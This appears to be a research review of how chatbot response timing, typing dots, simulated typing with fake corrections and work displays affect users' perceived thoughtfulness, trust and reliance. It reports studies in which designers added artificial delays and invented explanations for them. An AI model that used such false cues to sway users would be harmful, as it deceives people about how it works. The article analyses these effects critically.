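# Timing, typing indicators and pauses as means of persuasion in conversational AI

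## How a chatbot's reply gets its timing, and why people read meaning into it

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in written or spoken language. Most chatbots now in wide use run on large language models, which compose a reply one small piece of text at a time. A reply's delivery is everything about how it reaches the user apart from its words. It includes when the reply starts, how fast it arrives, whether it comes as one message or several, and what the screen shows while the user waits, such as the three dots of a typing indicator or a label that reads "thinking". In a voice system, it also includes the pauses.

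Operators make most of these timing choices for cost or convenience. But people draw conclusions from timing. They may take a pause as a sign of thought or trouble, and an operator who knows this can choose a pause that gives the impression it wants. How much such choices affect what people believe and do depends partly on where the timing comes from, because only some of the waiting is avoidable.

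### From the user's message to the screen

When a user sends a question, it crosses the network to the provider's data center, where software routes it to a machine that runs the model. If that machine is busy, the message queues, and the queue can be the longest part of the wait. In *Andes*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2024) replayed an hour of recorded traffic on a server with eight graphics processors, and requests waited an average of 10.4 seconds for their first piece of text. The server handled requests in order of arrival, so during a surge new ones waited behind long ones already under way. This delay results from how much hardware the provider buys and how the server schedules the work, and no one adds it on purpose.

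Next the model has to process the prompt and any earlier conversation the software sends with it. This is quick for an ordinary chat message but takes longer as the text grows. Engineers measure that length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The research group Epoch AI timed several models with reasoning switched off and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol takes about 1.3 seconds to begin answering a prompt of 50,000 tokens, and about 17 seconds at 850,000.

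Many current models then generate reasoning before they answer, and the user sees either a summary of that reasoning or none of it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, puts the length of this hidden reasoning at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. At 100 tokens a second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would delay the start of the answer by 20 seconds. The model adjusts the amount of reasoning to the difficulty of the request, and the product's developer sets an effort level that raises or lowers that amount. On the strongest Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer can't turn reasoning off but can choose whether to receive a summary of it. The newer models leave the summary out by default, and the answer then starts sooner because the server has no reasoning text to send first.

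Reasoning time is partly required and partly designed. Once the developer has set the effort level, the model needs time to do the computation. The developer chooses that level, but more for quality and cost than for how the wait feels. Where speed matters, OpenAI suggests having the model write a short preamble before its deeper reasoning. This is more clearly a design choice, because text appears sooner but the answer comes no earlier.

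The time from the user's message to the first visible or audible part of the reply is the response delay. For language models engineers measure it as time to first token. After that the pace depends on the model, the hardware and the load, and filters that check the text for harmful content add some time of their own. Microsoft's *Performance and latency* gives the arithmetic:

time to last token = time to first token + (time between tokens × number of tokens)

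A 300-token answer is roughly 230 words long. If the model starts answering after 2 seconds and generates 25 tokens a second, it finishes after 2 + (300 ÷ 25) = 14 seconds. Streaming, which means showing the text piece by piece as the model generates it, lets the user start reading at second 2 instead of second 14, although the full answer still takes 14 seconds.

The last stretch belongs to the interface, and there the operator has nearly free rein, since text that already exists can sit in a buffer for as long as anyone likes. The same 300 tokens could reach the screen in any of these ways:

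| Delivery of the same 300 tokens | First text appears | Last text appears |
|---|---|---|
| Streamed as the model generates them | 2 s | 14 s |
| Generated in full, then shown at once | 14 s | 14 s |
| Stored copy of an earlier answer, shown at once | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Held back to reading speed (4.8 tokens a second) | 2 s | 64.5 s |
| Held back for 20 seconds, then streamed | 20 s | 32 s |

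Each of these timings has a real example. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government chatbot-comparison site that sometimes replayed a stored answer, filling the screen in a fraction of a second. Liu and colleagues built a "token pacer" in the user's app that collects text as it arrives and releases it at the user's reading speed. Google's Bard chatbot did much the same, according to *Eloquent* (2024). For an experiment in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had their server hold back the model's text until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, then stream it at 25 tokens a second.

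Designed delay is waiting time added on purpose, beyond what computing and transmitting the reply require. The reading-speed row contains about 50 seconds of it and the bottom row contains 18. The 50 seconds delay anyone who wants to skim to the last line. Liu and colleagues would object that they don't delay the user, since no one can take in text faster than they read, but that is true only of someone who reads every word in order.

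Developers also design the timing of replies for reasons other than persuasion. Liu and colleagues pace the text so that the server can handle other users' requests in the meantime. Xiao and Yang (2025), in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, propose slowing the stream in dense passages and speeding it up in easy ones, and estimate that this reduces computing by up to 16.8%. AI SDK's *smoothStream*, a function that any developer can add to a chat product, releases text word by word, 10 milliseconds apart by default, for "a more natural reading experience". In *Latency optimization*, OpenAI advises developers to let users watch progress instead of merely waiting, and acknowledges that spinners and displays of the steps under way have a "mostly psychological effect".

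A nine-second silence looks the same to the user whether it comes from a queue, hidden reasoning or a timer, so the user has to guess the cause.

### Why a wait seems to mean something

People interpret a chatbot's pauses using a lifetime of practice with other people's. In spoken conversation, the usual gap between turns is about 200 milliseconds, which is less time than it takes to produce a word. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts production at over 600 milliseconds, so people seem to prepare their reply while the other person is still talking. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that Stivers and colleagues compared answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found a mean gap of 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. Answers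 that confirmed came faster than answers that didn't.

The norm isn't quite universal. In recorded conversations in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, about half the silences lasted more than 0.9 seconds, according to *Expanded transition spaces*. But in most languages researchers have timed, a two-second gap is far longer than usual, and people notice it.

How people interpret a silence depends on who is talking. Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, filmed ten-minute conversations between 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends, then had each person watch the film and rate, moment by moment, how connected they had felt. Strangers' ratings fell going into a gap of more than two seconds and fell again coming out of it. Friends' ratings rose going into such gaps, which were also more common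 between friends. The silences arose naturally, so the ratings can't show that silence caused the feeling. Templeton and colleagues also cite experiments that come closer to showing cause, in which people suspect reluctance or disagreement when researchers lengthen the gap between a request and the response.

It is not obvious how any of this applies to typed chat. Two seconds is a long silence in speech, but a person typing 70 words a minute would need more than three minutes to write a 230-word reply. A user who judges a chatbot by human timing therefore has to choose between the timing of speech and the timing of typing.

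Researchers have three main explanations of how people respond to a machine's pace, and they conflict.

Social response theory holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines, even when they know that no one is there. On this view, a reply after a humanlike delay should feel more like contact with someone, and an instant reply should feel artificial. By the same rules, a machine that takes too long can seem reluctant or distracted, as a person would.

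The effort heuristic is the tendency to judge work as better when more effort seems to have gone into it. Kruger and colleagues (2004), as summarized by Chen and colleagues, found that people rated a poem or a painting more highly after hearing that it had taken longer to make. This suggests that people should also rate a slow machine's work more highly, and research on the labor illusion, the higher value people place on a service when they watch it work, points the same way. But Efendić and colleagues (2020), also described by Chen and colleagues, found that people judged slow predictions from an algorithm as less accurate and relied on them less. People took the slowness as a sign of effort, but they thought prediction was easy for an algorithm, so the effort didn't make them value its predictions more. The heuristic seems to apply only when people believe the task is hard for whoever,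 or whatever, is doing it.

According to expectancy violations theory, a reply that comes faster or slower than the user expects draws attention to its timing, and the user looks for a reason. The theory doesn't predict one general reaction to a slow chatbot, because expectations depend on what the user is used to. Someone who has only chatted with other people may find an instant reply odd, while someone who uses chatbots daily may find a delayed one irritating. The setting matters too. *The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience* notes that people want speed from customer service, whereas a moderate delay may make a virtual companion seem more human. Because the theory is so flexible, researchers can explain almost any result by supposing the right expectation, unless they measure it beforehand.

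Several theories predict how someone will react to waiting nine seconds for a chatbot's career advice. By the effort heuristic, the advice should seem more considered, provided the user thinks career advice is hard for a computer. By social response theory, the wait should add to the sense of company if it resembles a person writing, and subtract from it if it resembles a person hesitating. By expectancy violations theory, the wait should annoy a user accustomed to two-second replies and pass unnoticed by one accustomed to reasoning models. An older, simpler view treats waiting as just a drawback. Tan and colleagues recount the classic guidance for software, which is that a response feels immediate up to about 0.1 seconds, keeps the user's train of thought intact up to about 1 second, and loses the user's attention at about 10. Nine seconds is nearly at that limit. At least one of these accounts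 will fit whatever the user feels, so a good or bad rating alone does little to show which is right.

### What delivery can change

What the researchers measured also matters. Social presence is the feeling of being in contact with another being, which researchers measure with questionnaires. Perceived quality is people's judgment of the answer, which they express as a rating or a vote between two answers. Trust is the belief that one can depend on the system. Most studies ask people about it, though some observe reliance, which is whether people use the advice. Attachment is an emotional bond that outlasts a single conversation. Compliance is doing what the system recommends or requests, as distinct from rating it well. Continued use is whether people ask another question or come back another day, which server logs record.

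Feeling that a chatbot is present, trusting it and complying with it are separate effects, and each supposed link from one to the next needs its own evidence. Some of these links fail when researchers test them. Tan and colleagues had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with an AI assistant. Those who waited 2 seconds for each reply rated the replies as less thoughtful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds did, but the researchers found no difference in the logs in how the groups worked with the assistant. Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern in natural use. When congestion slowed the answers, the delay had no detectable effect on how people voted on them, but visitors whose first exchange was slow were less likely to ask a second question, by about 1.3 percentage points for each doubling of the wait.

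Part of the reason is how the outcomes are measured. A vote between two answers can't show the effect of a delay that slows both. Participants who have to finish an assigned task will keep going however the wait feels, so the logs from such a study are weak evidence of whether people would choose to stay. Sometimes the outcomes could also properly move in opposite directions. A user who trusts an answer has less need to ask a follow-up question, and the logs don't distinguish that user from one who gave up.

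A pause can change how people receive the reasons in a message, though it adds no reason of its own to take a job or stay in a conversation. People may think the source more thoughtful or more caring, read more closely, or still be there when the next message arrives. The claim to test is therefore that changing the delivery, with the words held fixed, changes what people believe, choose or do. If people rate the career advice above as more thoughtful after nine seconds than after two, delivery has changed their appraisal, and if more of them then take the job, it has also persuaded them.

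Users who take a long wait as a sign of thought are sometimes right. A model that reasons for 20 seconds does more computing than it would in two, and its answer may well be better as a result. But if a timer added the delay, users are wrong to infer more thought, because the model did no extra computing during it.

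## Waiting for the answer to begin: effects on perceived thought, trust and reliance

Tan and colleagues used this kind of timer in an experiment that varied only the wait before the text began, which was 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants saw a pulsing cursor and no "thinking" label. The experiment used GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT.

The 240 participants were American adults who used an AI assistant at least once a month. About half did three writing tasks, such as inventing a slogan for a school collaboration platform. The others did three advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who wants to quit marketing and become an artist. Each participant's delay stayed the same across all three tasks. At the end, participants rated the assistant's responses on seven qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

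Delay affected two of the seven ratings, thoughtfulness and usefulness. Average thoughtfulness was 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9. In their abstract, Tan and colleagues group 9 and 20 seconds together for both ratings, but for usefulness only 2 and 9 seconds differed reliably. They found no reliable effect of delay on clarity, relevance, understanding, trust or whether the answers met expectations.

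These differences are small. A third of a point is about 0.3 standard deviations here, and all the averages are near the top of the scale. Testing seven ratings also raises the chance of a false positive. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.7%. The thoughtfulness result (p = .007) is almost exactly at that threshold, and the usefulness result (p = .028) does not meet it. The evidence is therefore decent for thoughtfulness but only suggestive for usefulness.

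Average trust ranged from 5.80 to 6.19 across the conditions, and delay had no detectable effect on it. An operator who slows a chatbot down to win users' confidence would presumably care most about this rating.

In the logs, participants sent about as many messages and copied text about as often at every delay. But they had assigned tasks to finish, and the interface locked the send, edit and regenerate buttons while an answer was pending, so nobody could interrupt a slow one. Participants sent five or six prompts on average, so the 20-second group waited less than two minutes longer in total than the 2-second group, in a session of about 25 minutes. The logs also contain no measure of compliance. The advice concerned fictional coworkers and friends, and no participant had to decide whether to follow it.

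### Who and what the comparison left out

Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people, about a fifth of those who otherwise qualified, because their typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. Waits can run over because a server can delay text but can't speed up a slow model or network. The researchers set the limit as a percentage because people notice extra time roughly in proportion to the length of the wait, so an extra second is more noticeable in a 2-second wait than in a 20-second one.

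The rule ensures that "2 seconds" means about 2 seconds, but it allows only 0.4 seconds of slack in the shortest condition, compared with 4 seconds in the longest. Random assignment makes groups comparable, and dropping people because of something that happened after assignment can undo that. For example, long prompts and poor connections both slow replies, and people who write long prompts may be harder to please. If the rule removed such people mainly from the 2-second group, that group's ratings would come from a different mix of people. The final groups are nearly equal in size, at 79, 80 and 81 people, which is mildly reassuring, though an analysis that kept everyone in their original group would be more reassuring.

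The answers also differed from person to person, because participants wrote their own prompts and GPT-4o answered them live. Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, reported that the chatbot gave the same answers at every delay, but only the model was the same. Randomization should even out these differences unless the delay changed what people asked, and 12 participants, seven of them in the 20-second group, said it had changed how they worked. One packed as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid a second round. Fuller prompts often get better answers, so better answers may explain some of the higher ratings at 20 seconds, though probably not much, since so few people were involved.

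### What participants took the wait to mean

About 27% of people who waited 2 seconds for every reply reported noticing a delay, compared with 66% of those who waited 9 seconds and 82% of those who waited 20.

The researchers asked the 140 people who had noticed the delay how it affected them, and sorted the answers into themes. An answer could fall under more than one theme.

| Theme | People (of 140) |
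|---|---|
| Little or no effect | 63 |
| The AI was thinking or processing | 43 |
| Something might be wrong with the system or connection | 20 |
| The wait was acceptable if the answer was good | 19 |
| Changed how they prompted | 12 |
| Frustration, anxiety or distraction | 10 |
| Used the time to plan or reread | 5 |

All five participants who used the waiting time were in the 9-second group. Doubts about the system were most common in the 20-second group, where one participant wrote that the response time "made me question if my internet cut off".

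Felicia Tan told Washington Square News that people attribute the wait to "the AI deliberating, the AI thinking". That is a plausible explanation of the ratings, and 43 people, or 18% of the full sample, described something like it. But the question they were answering mentioned thoughtfulness as one of the qualities the delay might have affected. Tan and colleagues present the counts only as a description, so it remains unclear whether the people who inferred deliberation also gave the higher ratings.

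### When every delay was artificial

Before language models, most chatbots matched a message to a scripted reply in a fraction of a second, so a longer wait was usually deliberate. Some operators added a delay because instant replies bothered people. Lufthansa slowed its chatbot Mildred after customers complained about its speed, according to Gnewuch, Morana and Adam (2022).

*Faster Is Not Always Better* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018), an earlier online experiment on customer service, compared a chatbot that replied almost instantly with one whose delays grew with the complexity of its reply and of the message before it. Participants rated the delayed chatbot as more humanlike and socially present, and were more satisfied with the conversation.

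The delays in this line of research are shorter than "humanlike" might suggest. Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024), in *Explaining the Wait*, adapted the 2018 method and published the arithmetic. They score each sentence of the reply with a formula for reading difficulty and convert the score into seconds:

complexity = 0.39 × words + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

delay = 0.2 × ln(complexity + 0.5) + 0.5

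A sentence of 20 words and 30 syllables scores 9.9 and adds 0.97 seconds, while one of 10 words and 15 syllables adds 0.87 seconds. Because of the logarithm, the chatbot waits a little under a second per sentence, almost regardless of length. A person typing 70 words a minute would need 17 seconds for the longer sentence. Zhang and colleagues first tried a rule closer to real typing, 50 milliseconds per character, which comes to about 15 seconds for a 50-word answer. Eight of their ten test users found it too slow.

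In a 2022 experiment, Gnewuch and colleagues had 202 students ask a chatbot about cheaper mobile phone plans in a laboratory. The students knew it was a chatbot, and it replied either within 0.4 seconds or after an average of 2.3 seconds. The delay raised ratings of the chatbot's social presence by 0.69 points on a 7-point scale among students who had never used a chatbot, but lowered them by 0.51 points among those who had. Through its effect on social presence, the delay also raised novices' intention to use the chatbot again by 0.45 points and lowered experienced users' intention by 0.15 points. It made no difference whether the delay was fixed or scaled to complexity.

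This fits expectancy violations theory, but both groups rated the delayed chatbot about the same. They differed on the instant one, where experienced users felt 1.13 points more social presence than novices did. The drop for experienced users is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.02 to −0.01. The researchers couldn't assign past experience at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

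This result may not hold for experienced users today. Gnewuch and colleagues counted people as experienced if they had used the chatbots of the time, which usually answered at once, unlike today's reasoning models.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as slow. Gnewuch and colleagues called 2.3 seconds a delay, but Tan and colleagues used about the same wait as their fastest condition. In the 2025 Taiwanese study of 160 younger and older adults, the fast chatbot took about 3 seconds to reply and the slow one took 10 to 60. Findings that "delayed" replies feel more human and findings that they feel worse may both be right, because they concern waits of different lengths.

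Kim, Shams and Kim (2025), in *From Seconds to Sentiments*, tested a range of delays close to Tan's but found the opposite at the long end. They showed 214 students a video of a chatbot that took a hotel booking and replied instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20. Long waits lowered satisfaction, although typing dots softened the effect. The 20-second video ran more than two minutes longer than the instant one, and nearly all the extra time was waiting, for a task that most people would think easy for a computer. Kim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Moon (1999) in which people found information more persuasive after a delay of 5 to 10 seconds than after 0 to 1 or 13 to 18. If there is a best delay, these results suggest it is several seconds, but the tasks differ too much to give a precise figure.

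### Telling users why they are waiting

An operator could tell people the cause of a delay so that they don't have to guess. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 194 people, who watched a video of someone asking a chatbot about astronomy. The chatbot answered either in about 0.3 seconds or after a delay of about 3.9 seconds for a typical answer. In half of the videos, it also gave an explanation. The instant chatbot wrote that it was searching its knowledge base, and the delayed one wrote that it was using the question to "generate the answer from my latest AI model".

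| Average trust (1 to 7) | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.58 | 6.04 |
| Delayed | 5.91 | 5.81 |

Without an explanation, viewers trusted the delayed chatbot somewhat more. Zhang and colleagues report p = .044 for that comparison, but they used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about .09, so this is weak evidence that delay builds trust. The explanation raised trust in the instant chatbot but had no detectable effect on trust in the delayed one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people now expect systems like ChatGPT to take a moment, so an instant answer needs explaining. Unlike Gnewuch and colleagues, they found no effect of delay on social presence, but their participants watched a conversation instead of having one, and rated both speeds as fast.

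Neither explanation was true, because both chatbots showed answers the researchers had prepared in advance, and a formula set the delay. In the instant condition, a made-up sentence about how the chatbot worked raised trust by nearly half a point, more than the delay alone did.

### Whether people take the advice

These studies measured what people said about a chatbot. Research on algorithms that give predictions and estimates comes closer to measuring behavior, and its results conflict more sharply.

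*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In several of them, participants imagined forecasting product sales with help from either a colleague or an algorithm. They read how quickly each prediction had come (for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause") and rated how accurate they thought it was. In the third study, slow predictions from a colleague scored 4.85 out of 7 and fast ones 3.34. For the algorithm, the difference was reversed and much smaller, with 4.69 for slow predictions and 4.91 for fast ones.

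In another of the studies, participants rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and consult a colleague. The average was 3.90 out of 7 after slow predictions and 3.48 after fast ones. A separate group, who learned nothing about the algorithm's speed, averaged 3.54. The difference therefore seems to come from slow predictions reducing trust rather than fast ones increasing it.

In the last study, two hundred people saw an algorithm's forecasts for 12 English football matches, each labeled with a response time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They then chose three forecasts and earned five pence for each one that came true. The researchers assigned the times at random, so speed did not indicate which forecasts were better, but people still chose fast forecasts 63.5% of the time. Americans, who knew less about the league, did so more often than British participants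 (67.6% against 59.3%). Because the study measured choices and not just ratings, it is among the clearest evidence that timing can change what people rely on.

However, participants in these studies only read about the algorithm's speed and did not wait for it themselves. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) had people experience the delay while doing simple visual recognition tasks, online or in person, with advice from a faster or slower algorithm. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, reports that people followed a good algorithm more, and a bad one somewhat less, when it was slow. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare the algorithm's way of estimating with their own.

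Tan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people take slowness for deliberation, but that can't fully explain the result. If a delay only made an algorithm seem more thoughtful, people would also follow its bad advice more. Participants followed bad advice less, which required noticing that it was bad, so the extra time seems to have improved their own thinking. Designers call a slowdown with this purpose "positive friction."

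In *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) gave 116 students advice from an AI in a laboratory experiment with financial incentives. The students showed less algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, when response times were long. This held both for tasks that call for quick intuition and for tasks that call for slow reasoning.

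### What could reconcile these results

Efendić and colleagues favor task difficulty as the explanation. In two studies of 100 people each, they told participants that a forecast was easy, because nine or ten pieces of information were available, or very difficult, because there were only one or two. When the task was difficult, participants judged slow forecasts to be more accurate than fast ones. When it was easy, they judged slow forecasts to be less accurate in one study and no different in the other.

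This would explain a good deal, since people may well think that rewriting a delicate email is hard for a machine and booking a hotel room is easy. It could also explain part of Park's result, because Efendić and colleagues give image recognition as an example of a task that is easy for people but was hard for algorithms at the time.

But difficulty doesn't explain everything, because slowness still helped the colleague more than the algorithm in both studies even when participants knew how hard the forecast was. In a supplementary study, Efendić and colleagues described the forecaster as having average expertise, and slow predictions then seemed more accurate whether they came from a person or an algorithm. An effect that reverses after such a small change in description is a poor basis for product design. Tan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of delay differed between writing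 and advice, but they didn't ask how hard people thought the tasks were for the AI.

It also matters whether users can judge the advice for themselves. Participants in the football study couldn't check forecasts for matches still to be played, so speed was one of the few cues they had, and those who knew least about the league relied on it most. Park's participants could look at the image and form their own estimate. The extra time to think during a wait helps only if people have something to consider. A user who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar medical condition is probably more like the football participants, while one who asks for comments on their own essay is more like Park's.

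Ratings of a slow system can fall as people gain experience with it. In one of the football studies, Efendić and colleagues showed each person 12 forecasts that were either all fast or all slow. Between the first forecast and the last, quality ratings fell from 4.33 to 3.96 for slow forecasts but hardly changed for fast ones, from 4.77 to 4.74. Tan's participants gave their ratings once, after a single session, so it is unknown whether an answer that takes nine seconds still seems more thoughtful after a month of daily use. Tan and colleagues expect that the impression may weaken as people learn how quickly these systems can work.

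The length of the wait does little to explain the conflict between Tan and Efendić. People judged football forecasts less favorably after a delay of 11 to 13 seconds, but found GPT-4o's answers more thoughtful after delays of 9 and 20 seconds. How people learned about the delay is a more likely explanation. A label showing the response time is hard to miss, whereas a third of the people who waited nine seconds didn't report a delay. Most of Efendić's participants also saw both fast and slow predictions from the same source, so they could compare them. In those studies, an analysis of only the first prediction each person saw found no effect of speed on ratings of the algorithm. But comparison can't be the full explanation, because people who saw only one speed in the 12-forecast study still penalized slowness.

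Perceived difficulty and the accuracy of the advice are the best-supported explanations because researchers deliberately varied each one. However, none of these experiments varied the two together while making people actually wait. The evidence suggests that users of a career-advice chatbot will probably find its advice a little more thoughtful after a nine-second wait than after a two-second wait, but whether more of them will follow it is still a guess.

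In the table, "rating" includes stated intentions, and every effect is that of the longer wait.

| Study | Waits compared | Outcome | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 2, 9 and 20 s | Thoughtfulness (rating) | Higher: 5.76, 6.09 and 6.11 of 7 |
| Tan and colleagues | 2 and 9 s | Usefulness (rating) | Higher: 6.19 to 6.44 of 7 |
| Tan and colleagues | 2, 9 and 20 s | Trust (rating); prompts and copying (actions) | No detectable change |
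| Gnewuch and colleagues, 2018 | Near-instant and scaled to complexity | Humanness, social presence, satisfaction (ratings) | Higher |
| Gnewuch and colleagues, 2022 | 0.2–0.4 s and 2.3 s on average | Social presence (rating) | Novices +0.69, experienced users −0.51, on a 7-point scale |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 0.3 and 3.9 s, no explanation | Trust (rating) | Slightly higher: 5.58 to 5.91 of 7, weak evidence |
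| Kim and colleagues | Instant, 5 and 20 s | Satisfaction (rating) | Lower after long waits |
| Efendić and colleagues | Described as fast or slow | Accuracy of an algorithm's prediction (rating) | Slightly lower: 4.91 to 4.69 of 7 |
| Efendić and colleagues | Labeled 1–3 s or 11–13 s | Forecasts picked for a bonus (choice) | Lower: 36.5% of picks were slow forecasts |
| Park and colleagues | Faster and slower algorithm | Advice followed (action) | Good advice more, bad advice somewhat less |
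| Lebedeva and colleagues | Short and long | Algorithm aversion in an incentivized task (action) | Lower |

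## Typing indicators, simulated typing and displays of thinking

Tan's participants saw only a pulsing cursor while they waited. Many chat products show more, such as dots that suggest someone is typing, text that appears with a typist's hesitations and corrections, or a panel describing what the chatbot is "thinking". Each implies a reason for the wait, and that reason may be false.

### Typing dots

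Designers developed typing indicators for people chatting by text, who can't see each other and need another way to tell whose turn it is. The indicators are mostly accurate between people because they appear when someone presses keys. A chatbot presses no keys, so "typing" is false if taken literally. The indicator is accurate as a looser sign that a reply is coming if the model is still working on its answer. It is misleading if the answer is ready and a timer is holding it back, as in scripted chatbots with a designed delay.

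Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018), in *The Chatbot is typing*, tested two designs of typing indicator in an online experiment. In their preliminary results, graphical indicators raised ratings of the chatbot's social presence, but only among novices. Similarly, in the 2022 laboratory study, delays made a chatbot seem more present only to people who had never used one. Perhaps graphical indicators suggest a person only to people who haven't yet learned that chatbots display them too. If so, the effect should be weaker now that chatbots are familiar, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

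The hotel-booking videos from Kim and colleagues came in two versions, one with animated dots during the wait and one without. Without dots, average satisfaction was 5.67 out of 7 when the chatbot replied instantly, 5.62 after 5 seconds and 4.40 after 20. With dots, the 20-second chatbot scored 5.45, so the dots prevented most of the drop in satisfaction. They made no detectable difference at the two shorter delays. This finding comes from a single experiment, because the paper's second study varied how sympathetic the chatbot's wording was and did not vary the dots.

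Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to social presence. In their analysis, a long wait without dots made the chatbot feel less present, which lowered satisfaction. The evidence for this is weak, because their statistical model of social presence explained only 6% of the variation in the ratings and was not significant overall (p = .09). A simpler explanation is that dots show the system hasn't frozen, a worry that some of Tan's participants mentioned. A spinner might give the same reassurance without suggesting a person, but Kim and colleagues didn't test one. The dots made up for the harm of a long wait but had no detectable benefit when the reply was quick.

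### Text typed with hesitations and corrections

Simulated typing imitates a person writing. Zhou and Hu (2024), in *Beyond Words*, built a chatbot that fetches a complete reply from GPT-3.5 and then "types" it on the screen behind a flashing cursor. The software draws the time for each character, the pause before each word and the speed of each deletion from a bell curve, so the rhythm varies as a person's would. To imitate corrections, it replaces a random word with a synonym from an online dictionary, or it inserts or deletes text.

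The software selects the word at random, but the user sees what looks like a writer having second thoughts about it. A language model wouldn't normally produce this display on its own, because most models add text in order and don't go back to delete it.

Zhou and Hu ran a pilot in which each participant chatted about hobbies with three versions of the chatbot. They called each version a "partner" and didn't reveal whether it was a person or a machine. They recruited 20 people but could use the data from only 11.

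| Average rating (1 to 5) | Plain | Hesitation only | Hesitation and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 4.55 | 3.45 | 3.82 |
| Naturalness | 2.91 | 2.27 | 3.00 |
| Human-likeness | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.91 |
| Competence | 3.45 | not given | 3.82 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Six of the 11 participants chose the version that corrected itself as their favorite, three chose the plain one and two chose the one that only hesitated. This is weak evidence of a preference, because if everyone had chosen at random, one of the three versions would have received six or more votes about 37% of the time.

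In their comments, participants tended to take self-correction as a sign of intelligence. Some called the self-correcting version "smarter" or more genuine, though one found the imitation of a person "creepy". They described the version that only hesitated as "dumb" and "robotic". This may be because a pause alone could just mean a slow machine, whereas a correction suggests that something has checked the text. Another participant, who evidently knew something about language models, mistook the invented corrections for the model's real working and advised hiding the "intermediate output of the autoregressive model".

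The replies also differed, and participants complained that the hesitating version repeated itself and lost track of the conversation. Some of its poor results may therefore come from what it wrote. Zhou and Hu note that in most earlier studies, typing errors made a chatbot seem less human. Those chatbots generally left their errors uncorrected, so if self-correction does help, the benefit probably comes from the correction rather than the error. Confirming this would require a much larger experiment with identical replies.

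### Whether the answer exists before the animation starts

Zhou and Hu's chatbot had its whole answer ready before the first letter appeared. Kereopa-Yorke (2025), in *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability*, claims that the same is true of commercial chatbots in general, including ChatGPT and Claude, and that their typing animations and gradually appearing text are "entirely disconnected from the actual computation process". If this were right, the effort displayed by nearly every chatbot on the market would be simulated.

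Chatbots ordinarily stream their answers, so that description is wrong in general. Chen and colleagues describe unfolding as the default for generative AI, and on the site they studied, the stored answers, which were already complete, were the ones that appeared all at once.

Kereopa-Yorke's visual analysis of interfaces can't show whether an answer is streamed as it is generated or replayed once complete, because the two can look identical. Comparing when short and long answers start to appear can distinguish them. If a model starts after 2 seconds and generates 25 tokens a second, a 50-token answer is complete after 4 seconds and a 300-token answer after 14. An interface that waited for the complete text would start showing the longer answer 10 seconds later than the shorter one, whereas with streaming both would start at 2 seconds. A log of the data arriving at the user's device would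 be more direct evidence.

Kereopa-Yorke also observes that text in ChatGPT and Claude appears with a natural typing rhythm and occasional pauses, while early versions of DeepSeek were more uniform, and attributes this to different design philosophies. That may be right, but variations in server load and network delay also make text appear unevenly if the interface doesn't smooth the stream.

The claim holds for some software, such as scripted chatbots that type out a stored reply. An interface that smooths the stream, as Google's Bard did, also displays text somewhat later than the model generates it. But in an ordinary streamed answer, the user is right to think that the model is still generating the answer. It would be a mistake to read a pause in the stream as hesitation, because a model ordinarily does about the same amount of computing for each token. The pause more likely comes from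 the server or the network than from a difficult word.

### Showing the work

Dots and moving text suggest activity without showing what the activity is. The labor illusion experiments tested interfaces that also list the work. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 266 people search for a flight on a mock travel site. Some got their results at once. The rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds and saw either a progress bar alone or the same bar with a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. The search was simulated, and everyone received the same flights.

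People who saw the list rated the value of the service at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for people who saw only the bar. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew longer, and the list raised them by a similar amount at every length. Chen and colleagues interpret these experiments as showing that longer waits added no value when the displayed work was the same. A display needs a few seconds to appear, but these results don't support making the wait longer than that.

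In the second experiment, 118 people in a laboratory used two rival sites, one instant and one slow, and then said which they would choose. When the slow site listed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after 60 seconds. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60. It is striking that most people chose to wait a minute for the same results when the site listed its work, though the choice was hypothetical, since nobody was buying a ticket.

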